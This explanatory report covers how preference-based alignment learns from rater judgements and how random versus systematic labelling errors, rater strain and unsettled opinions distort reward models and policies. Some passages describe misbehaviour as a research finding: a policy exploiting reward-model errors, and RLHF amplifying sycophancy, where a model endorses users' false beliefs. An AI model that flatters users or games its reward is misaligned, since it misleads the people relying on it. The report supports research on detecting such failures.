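# Learning from aggregated human preferences, and whether it can detect unreliable sources

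## What do preference-based alignment methods learn from?

Preference-based alignment methods train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people picked. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022 and most large developers have used in some form since.

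A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. This makes it fluent, but, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes, it tends to reproduce whatever the text contained, including harmful and biased passages. Developers then usually train it on example answers written by people, but these are expensive to write, and for qualities like tone or politeness nobody can write down the one correct response. Most people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one themselves, so preference-based methods learn from these comparisons.

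Anyone whose judgement of a model's answers goes into training is a rater, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user.

### One comparison, from prompt to record

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on many chatbots. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma." GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

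Each training example is a preference label, which consists of the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. The label records less than the rater's full judgement. Some interfaces ask how much better the chosen answer is, and Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. But according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, developers reduced even those ratings to a binary choice before training on them, so a rater who was certain and one who barely leaned the same way produce identical labels. The label also doesn't show that the chosen answer was right, since it may only be less wrong than the other.

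### From choices to scores

To learn from the labels, developers need a rule connecting choices to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

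$$P(y_w \text{ chosen over } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If the Ramaphosa answer scores 3 and the Zuma answer 1, it is about 88%, so the prediction is that roughly one rater in eight will choose Zuma. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same 88%. Comparisons can therefore show how far apart two answers are, but not how good either is in absolute terms.

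Nobody observes the scores, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to estimate them. They typically replace the final layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula has no term for who made the choice or what condition they were in. Liu and colleagues point out that it implicitly assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism. The standard fitting procedure therefore treats a label from an exhausted rater like any other.

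### From scores to a new model

The language model being trained is called the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For years the standard algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization, which changes the policy in small steps.

Left to itself this process goes wrong. The reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that chases its scores hard enough ends up producing answers that score well because of the reward model's errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

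$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's and is zero when the two are identical. The number $\tau$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. At the exact optimum, the odds of one answer over another that scores one point lower are $e^{1/\tau}$ times what they were under the starting model. This factor is about 2.7 when $\tau$ is 1 and about 7.4 when $\tau$ is 0.5. When the penalty is weak, small differences in score, including mistaken ones, can produce large differences in behaviour.

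Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the problem above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

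so an answer's score is, apart from the last term, a measure of how much more likely the trained model makes it than the starting model did. The last term is awkward to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between them. It cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the labels:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

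Suppose that partway through training the policy has doubled the probability of the Ramaphosa answer and halved that of the Zuma answer. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the implied chance of a rater choosing Ramaphosa is still only about 53%, and training on this label further raises the probability of the Ramaphosa answer relative to the Zuma answer. DPO is simpler to run than the two-stage method, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and so also lacks a term for the rater's condition.

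### Where the preferences come from

Much of the data behind the most popular chatbots comes from paid raters, whom developers hire through specialist vendors. Lambert describes a small contract worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. Anthropic still buys such work. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists preference selection among the tasks of workers it engages through data work platforms, but does not say how much of it they do.

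Some comparisons need a specialist. An untrained rater can say which of two legal memos reads better, but perhaps not which would hold up in court. Experts are scarce, and according to Lambert, buyers must book mathematics and programming work weeks ahead. Research on how best to use experts is also limited. *JudgmentBench* (2026) attributes the shortage of direct comparisons between expert preferences and expert scoring guides to a lack of data in which the same experts supplied both for the same tasks.

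Ordinary users supply preferences too. A chatbot may show two answers side by side and ask which is better, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer rather than comparing two, so it does not directly fit the Bradley-Terry formula, and developers who want to train on it need a method built for single ratings. Some developers use these signals in training, while others use them only to compare models.

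The last source is automated comparison. An AI judge costs far less than a person to compare two answers, and Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback according to written principles, made this approach well known. In some fields, such as mathematics, a program can build comparisons without a judge by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one.

### What human preferences still do in 2026

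Much of today's training doesn't need preferences. When software can check the answer to a task, such as a sum or a program that must pass tests, developers reward the model for getting it right. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge marks one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that software can't check, though this makes training depend on the judge. JudgmentBench counts rubrics and preferences as the two dominant kinds of supervision for such tasks.

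Developers still use preferences to shape how a chatbot talks to people. NVIDIA's unusually detailed training reports provide the clearest evidence. For its Nemotron 3.5 Super model, the company trained several specialist "teacher" models, then a single student to imitate each of them in its own field. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the conversation teacher learned mainly through RLHF, on data that included newly collected preferences. It guided the student on 20% of the prompts in the first stage of imitation, behind the teachers for agent tasks (35%) and reasoning (25%). In the second stage, which aimed to improve chat quality and vision, its share was 30%, the largest of any teacher. For an earlier model in the series, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also reports that the chat teacher went through repeated rounds of RLHF, while the software engineering teacher earned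 its final rewards by passing hidden tests.

AI judges can also depend on human preferences. NVIDIA's reward models are now language models that write out an assessment. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before scoring and ranking them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses this design instead of the traditional Bradley-Terry reward model because it generalises better. Its judge learned from HelpSteer3, a set of human annotations, and from votes by visitors to Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, as well as some synthetic safety data. Errors in the human labels can therefore reach the policy through such a judge, even though no human scores the policy's answers.

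It is hard to say how well one company's open recipe represents the rest. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF but disclose little about how they use it, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing reliance on RLHF, since many realistic tasks have no reliable checker. That paper introduces a new preference method, so its remark is weaker evidence than NVIDIA's percentages.

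### What the record leaves out

Finding bad judgements in preference data depends on what the collector recorded. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes an audit for labels that raters made under strain, and first considers what information an auditor would have. Datasets available for analysis typically include the prompt, the answers and the choice, often with timestamps and sometimes with rater IDs. They usually don't show how long the rater had been working, what they had read earlier that day, whether they had taken a break, how heavy their workload was or what support they had. Task assignment logs are often missing too, and mood is recorded only if someone asks about it.

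Each additional field makes another kind of check possible:

| What the record holds | What an auditor can look for |
|---|---|
| Prompt, answers and choice | Choices that lean differently on some topics than on others |
| The same, with timestamps | Sudden shifts in the choices, for instance after a change of instructions |
| The same, with rater numbers but no timestamps | Raters who often disagree with everyone else |
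| The same, with both | Drift within one person's session, long stretches without a gap, a recent run of distressing prompts |
| Workload, breaks, earlier exposure and mood as well | Whether a drift goes together with strain |

Without the last row, an auditor has only proxies. For example, a gap between two timestamps may be a rest or a different task for the same employer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that such proxies cannot establish the cause of a shift on their own. If nobody recorded a field at the time, it is generally impossible to reconstruct years later.

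### Person, label or moment

Suppose the South African record had instead listed "Jacob Zuma" as the preferred answer. The stored triple would be the same if the rater always picked the shorter answer to get through the queue. It would also be the same if a careful rater had hit the wrong button, or had stopped taking in anything past the first line at the end of a long shift spent reading about self-harm.

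The appropriate response depends on the source of the error. A rater who never reads what they are rating is an unreliable person, and a developer might discount all of their labels. Rater reliability here means how often someone's labels match the underlying preference that a statistical model infers from everyone's labels. It measures agreement with an estimated consensus, not with the truth, so a rater with unusual but sincere tastes can score badly. A slip of the finger produces an unreliable label, which a developer can correct or drop while keeping the person's other work. The end of a shift can be an unreliable moment, when a passing condition such as fatigue, stress or low mood may affect an hour of labels from someone who is dependable on most days.

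Unreliable people, bad labels and unreliable moments also require different evidence to detect. To find an unreliable person, an auditor needs a rater number and many of that person's labels. A single bad label may show up against other people's choices on the same comparison, if the developer collected more than one. Finding an unreliable moment requires the most information, because the auditor has to compare the same person's labels from different times, which takes both the rater number and timestamps. Preference records often contain only a prompt, two answers and a choice, so the question is which of these problems a developer can detect from them, and what the developer may fairly do with the labels afterwards.

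## Does training count every preference equally, and do the bad ones average out?

Standard preference training gives every label the same weight, whoever made it. Random errors in the labels tend to cancel out as more are collected, because they favour no particular kind of answer, but systematic errors favour the same kind of answer and remain however many labels a developer collects.

### Every label has the same weight

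A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible. For a reward model and $n$ preference labels, the standard loss is

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

Each label contributes one term to the sum, and DPO averages its loss over the labels in the same way. Both losses give every label the same factor, $1/n$, and neither has a term for the rater. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same uniform weighting in the successors of DPO.

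When training weights every label equally, raters who label more have more influence. A rater who makes 400 labels in a day has four times the influence of one who makes 100, so someone who clicks through without reading can count for more than a careful colleague.

Developers who collect several judgements of the same pair usually reduce them to one label by majority vote. Suppose five raters split three to two on one pair and all agree on another. Both pairs enter the dataset as one preferred answer and one rejected answer, so training treats them identically, as Huang and colleagues point out. If the developer had kept all five votes as separate labels, the loss for the split pair would be smallest when the model gave the majority's choice a 60% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, as it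 does for the unanimous pair.

Keeping the individual votes helps less than this arithmetic suggests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained reward models both on majority labels and on every individual vote, then tested them on 500 held-out examples from each of two datasets. The models, including those trained on every vote, scored the two answers in a pair about as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. One model, trained on combined ratings on a five-point scale, scored the answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. Where raters had strongly favoured opposite answers, the gap was 1.34 points, larger than for disputed pairs overall.

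### Surprising labels have more effect

Labels with equal weight in the loss can still change the model by different amounts. Each training step adjusts the scores in proportion to the slope of the loss. If the model currently scores the recorded winner $d$ units above the loser, the size of that slope is

$$1 - \sigma(d)$$

which is the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. A label that the model expected has little effect, and one that surprises it has a lot.

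Suppose a reward model already scores the right answer 2 units above the wrong one. A correct label then has a gradient weight of 0.12. If a rater presses the wrong button, the label has a weight of 0.88 because the recorded winner is 2 units behind. The flipped label changes the scores more than seven times as strongly as a correct one, and in the wrong direction. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, reports that the method weights examples in the same way, by how wrongly the policy's implied scores order the two answers.

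This weighting lets the model learn from its mistakes and stop adjusting once its predictions match the share of labels each answer receives. At a score gap of 2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 12% of raters will choose the lower-scoring answer. If 12 labels in 100 favor that answer, their combined effect (12 × 0.88) balances that of the other 88 (88 × 0.12), and the gap stops changing. Some labels for the lower-scoring answer are therefore expected, and without any the estimated gap would grow indefinitely, but labeling errors that add to them distort the estimate.

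The weight depends only on how surprising the label is, so a careful rater who spots a factual error everyone else missed has the same effect as an exhausted one who stopped reading. Similarly, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) observe in *Learning Where It Matters* that pairs with small score gaps may be informative hard cases or products of noisy labels, and that standard losses can give both large updates.

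### Where developers do distinguish between labels

Training pipelines do not always count every preference equally. Developers often filter out some labels before computing the loss, which gives those labels a weight of zero. Buyers of preference data expect to discard part of the early batches, and the original public release of HelpSteer2, a dataset from NVIDIA, left out samples on which raters disagreed strongly. However, filtering by disagreement removes sincere differences of taste along with mistakes.

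Some datasets also record how strong a preference was. In MultiPref, another public dataset, raters say whether the better answer is significantly or only slightly better, while HelpSteer2's raters score each answer from 1 to 5. Developers often reduce these ratings to a binary choice, but training can also use them directly. Zhang and colleagues tested one large reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, whose training combined the Bradley-Terry loss with a loss for predicting the ratings themselves. With this kind of method, a slight preference can affect the scores less than a strong one. But the strength rating comes from the same person in the same condition as the preference, and a tired rater can overstate a preference as easily as misjudge it.

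Training may also use rewards from sources other than human preferences, such as AI judges and automatic checks. Mixing sources reduces the overall influence of human labels, but it doesn't separate the good labels from the bad. Some methods try to do this by weighting labels by the rater's estimated reliability, which the standard losses don't do.

### Random errors shrink a preference, systematic errors can reverse it

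Suppose careful raters slightly prefer answer A to answer B, choosing it 55% of the time, and make up 80% of the pool. The other 20% don't read the answers and choose at random. Answer A then receives

$$0.8 \times 0.55 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.54$$

or 54% of the choices. It stays ahead, and it would do so even if most of the pool chose at random, because random choices move the share towards 50% but never past it.

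Now suppose the other 20% choose B nine times in ten, perhaps because B is shorter and they want to finish. Answer A receives

$$0.8 \times 0.55 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.46$$

and the reward model learns that B is better, although four raters in five lean towards A.

If the true share is 54%, B would still come out ahead by luck nearly one time in five with 100 labels. With 10,000 labels this would almost never happen, so random errors do average out in this case. But if the true share is 46%, collecting more labels only makes the wrong order more certain.

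Averaging does not fully remove even random errors. The share settles at 54% instead of 55%, so the model learns the right order but too small a gap. If mistakes flip a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all labels at random, the distance of any share from 50% is multiplied by $1 - 2\varepsilon$. With 10% of labels flipped, a 60% preference becomes 58%.

Systematic errors can most easily reverse a preference when careful raters are almost evenly split. In the example, raters who choose B 90% of the time need to make up just over 11% of the pool to reverse the order. If careful raters had chosen A 90% of the time, the raters favoring B would need to make up more than half the pool.

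### What happens when experimenters add random errors

To test whether bad preferences average out, experimenters usually swap the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of an existing dataset, then train on the result. Wu (2026) did this in *Aligning to Illusions* with 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy, the share of 8,552 untouched test pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher, by only 0.9 percentage points.

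This measure misses much of the damage because it depends only on which answer scores higher, not by how much. Wu also measured the average score gap. For a model with 86 million parameters, the gap halved once about 16% of labels were wrong, and for one with 2 billion, at about 33%. The formula above puts the halfway point for close pairs at 25%, so both results are roughly in the expected range. In the smaller model, the correlation between score and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped.

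Smaller gaps matter when a developer uses the scores to choose answers. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then had each damaged reward model pick the answer it scored highest, a procedure called best-of-N selection. The undamaged reward model then graded the picks. Selection helped less as errors increased, and with half the labels swapped it did no better than picking at random. Yet every damaged model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement. The undamaged model had learned from ordinary human labels, which also contain errors, so the test measures the effect of the added errors, not how far the picks were from the truth.

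Bad labels appear to do less damage in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) than in Wu's results, but the percentages in the two don't mean the same thing. A random label is right about half the time, so making half the labels random reverses only about a quarter of them. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% when a quarter of them were random and 75.7% when half were. It fell close to chance, at 53.2%, only when all of them were random.

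More data can compensate for random errors, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters, so that they had a reference score for every answer. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, had each one pick the best of up to 8,192 answers, and looked up the reference scores of the picks. The best improvement each model achieved grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

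They then made the labels noisy by drawing each one at random with its Bradley-Terry probability, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The improvement still followed the same curve, though slightly less closely. For the smallest model, the curve accounted for 95.1% of the variation between training sizes, compared with 99.2% without noise. Aouad and colleagues suggest that it takes more comparisons for the noise to average out and the pattern to become clear.

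The errors behind this one-in-three rate are the easiest kind to average out because they fall mostly on pairs whose answers are nearly equal, are independent of one another, and follow the pattern that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The curve persists despite the noise, but the noise could still make the improvement smaller at every training size without changing how it grows. Aouad and colleagues prove a theorem for noisy labels in which the guaranteed growth rate stays the same but is multiplied by a constant that depends on the amount of noise.

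### What happens when the errors lean one way

Cho and colleagues compared random and systematic errors. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with ordinary DPO on Anthropic's preference data. In one set of runs they flipped labels at random, and in the other they chose which labels to flip by answer length, so that the errors favoured shorter answers. The table shows how often the trained model ordered test pairs correctly.

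| Flip rate | Random flips | Flips favouring shorter answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. A 10% rate of flips favouring short answers wiped out nearly everything the model had learned and did more harm than a 40% rate of random flips. The figures don't fall smoothly, so small differences between rows mean little, but the columns differ widely at every rate up to 20%. One likely reason is that length is easy for a model to detect. Once it has learned that shorter answers win, it can apply the rule to every pair, including those with unchanged labels.

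Real errors probably fall somewhere between these extremes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes noise in preference data as typically dependent on the prompt, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Wu tested how much it matters which pairs are wrong by reversing either the 30% with the largest score gaps or the 30% with the smallest. The reward signal stayed largely intact when the clearest pairs were reversed but was nearly destroyed when the closest ones were. The smaller model ordered 40% of test pairs differently from the undamaged model after the close pairs were reversed, compared with 23% after the clear ones were. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the harm. If fatigue mainly affects difficult comparisons, it will cause errors mostly where they do the most damage.

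### From a shift in the labels to a shift in the model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out what would happen if strain moved raters' choices in a consistent direction. Whether stress does so is an empirical question, and their model only traces the consequences. Let $p_0$ be the probability that raters choose answer A under normal conditions, and let strain change it by $\delta$. If a fraction $f$ of all labels come from strained raters, the share choosing A becomes

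$$\bar{p} = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0 + \delta) = p_0 + f\delta$$

If strain affects 20% of labels and makes a choice of A 15 percentage points more likely in those labels, A's overall share rises by 3 points. The formula doesn't include the number of labels, so collecting more of them doesn't change the shift. In the earlier example of the raters who favoured B, $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = -0.45$, so the same formula gives a fall of 9 points, from 55% to 46%.

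The reward model then converts this share into a score gap. If it fits the pair exactly, the gap between A and B changes by

$$\Delta r = \log\frac{p_0 + f\delta}{1 - p_0 - f\delta} - \log\frac{p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

A move from 50% to 53% increases the gap by about 0.12. During policy optimization, the formula for the ideal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by

$$e^{\Delta r/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write it as $\lambda$). With $\tau$ at 1, the odds rise by only 13%. With $\tau$ at 0.1, they more than triple. A shift of 3 points in the labels can therefore become a large change in what the model writes.

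We can complete the earlier example with the same steps. In the table, we assume that $\tau$ is 0.1 and that the starting model was equally likely to write either answer.

| The other 20% of raters | Share choosing A | Score gap, A minus B | Policy's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge like the careful raters | 55% | 0.20 | 7.4 to 1 for A |
| Choose at random | 54% | 0.16 | 5.0 to 1 for A |
| Choose B nine times in ten | 46% | −0.16 | 5.0 to 1 for B |

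The policy also exaggerates honest preferences. When every rater is careful and 55% of choices favour A, the policy writes A in about 88% of the cases where it writes either A or B. Careless raters who choose at random reduce this share to 83%. Raters who lean towards B reverse the preference, so that the policy writes B in 83% of these cases.

Random errors are also easier to undo at this stage. When they shrink the score gaps within close pairs by a common factor, a developer can restore the policy's odds by reducing $\tau$ by the same factor. If the scores rank two answers in the wrong order, no value of $\tau$ corrects the order, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the policy favor the wrong answer more strongly.

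These numbers illustrate a mechanism, and the size of the effect in real systems has not been measured. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe their own values of $f$ and $\delta$ as illustrative. A real reward model fits many pairs at once, none of them exactly, and real training stops short of the ideal policy. The shift may also be close to zero on most prompts and large on a few, such as those about distress.

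### Why a thousand raters can count as 48

Raters at the same vendor may share a schedule, a supervisor and a stream of upsetting material, so their judgements may shift together. A standard formula from survey statistics, the Kish design effect, shows how much information this costs. If raters work in clusters of $n$ people, and each makes one label, the design effect is

$$D = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

The correlation $\rho$ measures how much more alike labels are within a cluster than between clusters, from 0 for no extra similarity to 1 for identical labels. Dividing the number of raters by $D$ gives the number of independent raters who would provide the same precision. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, $D$ is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide the same precision as about 48 independent raters. With a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent is about 25. These correlations are again illustrative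 because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

Correlation makes the average shift harder to detect but leaves its size at $f\delta$. With 1,000 independent raters, chance alone typically moves a share near 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, so a 3-point shift might stand out. With the equivalent of 48 independent raters, chance moves it by about 7 points, and a 3-point shift can't be distinguished from random variation.

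Hiring more people at the same sites does little to help. If the developer went from 1,000 raters at five sites, with 200 at each, to 10,000 at the same five sites, the formula would still give the equivalent of only about 50 independent raters. A bad week at one site might push its raters towards A, while a bad week at another pushes its raters towards B. These shifts favour no answer in the long run, but five sites are too few for them to cancel reliably, so for errors of this kind the number of separate working conditions matters more than the number of raters.

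### How optimization amplifies what raters favour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when a bias in the labels will grow during training. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth. Their case is a user who states a false belief, to which the model can respond by endorsing the belief or by correcting it. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. For the ideal policy, the rate of endorsement changes by exactly

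$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(A(y),\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}\big)$$

The covariance is over the answers the starting model would write, and $Z$ is the average of $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$ over them. Endorsement therefore becomes more common when this exponential is higher on average for endorsing answers than for correcting ones. Under a strong penalty, this happens when endorsing answers have the higher average score. Under a weak penalty, a few endorsing answers with extremely high scores can make endorsement more common even if endorsing answers score lower on average.

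Amplification also requires the starting model to show the behaviour reasonably often. Suppose every endorsing answer scores 0.12 more than every correcting one, the gap produced by a 53% preference, and $\tau$ is 0.1. A model that began by endorsing the false belief 20% of the time would end up endorsing it 45% of the time, while one that began at 1% would reach only about 3%.

Shapira and colleagues relate the scores to the raters' preferences using pairs of one endorsing and one correcting answer. For each pair, they convert the share of raters who prefer the endorsing answer into log-odds, then average the log-odds over all pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences correctly, endorsing answers get the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds are positive. If the model fits imperfectly, the average log-odds have to be large enough to outweigh the error.

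Counting which answer wins more often can give a different result from averaging the log-odds. Suppose raters prefer the endorsing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 10% of the time in the tenth. The endorsing answer wins most comparisons, but the average log-odds is slightly negative because the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences.

A balanced set of users does not remove this bias. Raters who reward agreement with the user favour whichever side of a debate the user takes. An auditor who checked only whether the labels leaned towards one side could miss the bias, even though the reward model had learned to reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may reward agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's mistaken belief. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt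 also judges the answers.

Their experiments test how reward scores affect behaviour. For factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply, they generated 64 responses endorsing the user's mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing responses had the higher average score. Best-of-N selection made endorsement more common on those prompts as the number of candidates grew, and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. A model trained with Proximal Policy Optimization also endorsed users' mistakes more often than it had before that training. These results are good evidence that optimization amplifies whatever the reward model scores highly, but weaker evidence about the raters, because the experiments measured only finished reward models' scores and did not trace the preference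 for agreement back to individual labels.

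## What makes a preference unreliable, and what does stress do to judgement?

Developers read a preference label as a sign that a person likes one answer better than another. But the person may have no opinion, misunderstand the task, or not know enough to judge. They may also be careless, dishonest, or so tired or upset that they judge differently from usual. Only some of these failures produce errors that cancel out over many labels.

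Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions behind the usual reading of labels: raters have a preference between the answers, the task captures it, and combining many raters' choices recovers the right result when they disagree. Other researchers had already criticised the third assumption, because disagreement can reflect real differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two. They sort responses into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts and genuine preferences, by how much each reveals about what the rater values.

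### Answers with no opinion behind them

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no real opinion on the question. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same survey questions at different times correlated only weakly on several political issues. Many respondents seemed to have no stable opinion. Later survey researchers suggested that people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an answer can change survey results dramatically, but a rater who has to pick one of two answers doesn't have that option.

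One rater in PRISM scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's polite greeting, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues class this as a non-attitude because a routine greeting gives raters little reason to prefer one score to another. They don't claim that all labels are like this. Raters probably have a stable preference when one answer is plainly better, and comparing two concrete answers can be easier than stating a view on a policy. Non-attitudes are more likely in judgements about harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

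Inattention is a simpler explanation for such raters' inconsistency, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the wording and the type of content. However, a rater can pass an attention check and still lose interest after rating dozens of greetings.

### Opinions assembled on the spot

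The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no ready-made ranking of their options and instead build a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. One sign of this is the preference reversal, in which people choose A over B but rate B higher when they judge each option separately. A developer who collects choices and one who collects ratings could therefore get opposite labels from the same person.

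A PRISM rater scored a chatbot's neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 once and 54 another time. The reply was both balanced and evasive, so the score may have depended on which quality the rater noticed. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a constructed preference can still be useful for training. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference for A. But the same percentage could come from someone whose choices depend on the wording or the order of the answers, and the model shouldn't learn that pattern.

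Wu tested how firmly raters hold on to their choices. Fifty people compared chatbot answers and explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer linking Lucifer's name to Venus, the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

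This experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a settled opinion. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The page displayed only one answer, so participants had to remember an unfamiliar text to notice the swap, and some gave reasons that fitted the answer they had picked.

### Misread tasks and different criteria

A measurement artifact occurs when the task fails or the rater carries it out badly. When a chatbot merely repeated the user's prompt, one rater gave the reply 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. A score of 1 is sensible for a useless reply, so the 47 suggests the rater hadn't read it carefully.

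Raters can also read carefully but apply a different criterion from the one the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which could mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may have a genuine preference and give the same answer every time, so asking again won't reveal the problem. If the raters want different things, a developer might train different models for them. If they only interpret the word differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions.

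Even genuine preferences can be only partly formed. One rater scored a chatbot's agreement with a statement about insurrection at 63 and later at 85. Ghafouri and colleagues count this as a real attitude that had not yet settled.

### Ignorance, carelessness and dishonesty

Some of these four categories cover more than one cause of a bad label. A rater who can't check a legal argument may guess, or may judge by what they can see, such as length or a confident tone. A dishonest rater may click at random for the pay, or may deliberately favour answers that promote a product or a political view.

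Careless raters sometimes repeat the same label without thinking. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. The trend was clear for only two of the annotators, whose long runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. Three people are too few to generalise from, and the runs could also have lengthened because neighbouring texts were more alike.

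The table shows what kind of error each problem tends to produce.

| Problem | Usual error |
|---|---|
| No opinion held | Random if the rater picks arbitrarily, systematic if they fall back on a shared habit |
| Opinion assembled on the spot | Random if different things catch each rater's eye, systematic if the same feature catches everyone's |
| Task misread | Random for isolated slips, systematic if the instructions mislead many people |
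| Criterion understood differently | Systematic relative to what the developer meant to measure |
| Lack of knowledge | Random if the rater guesses, systematic if they judge by length or tone |
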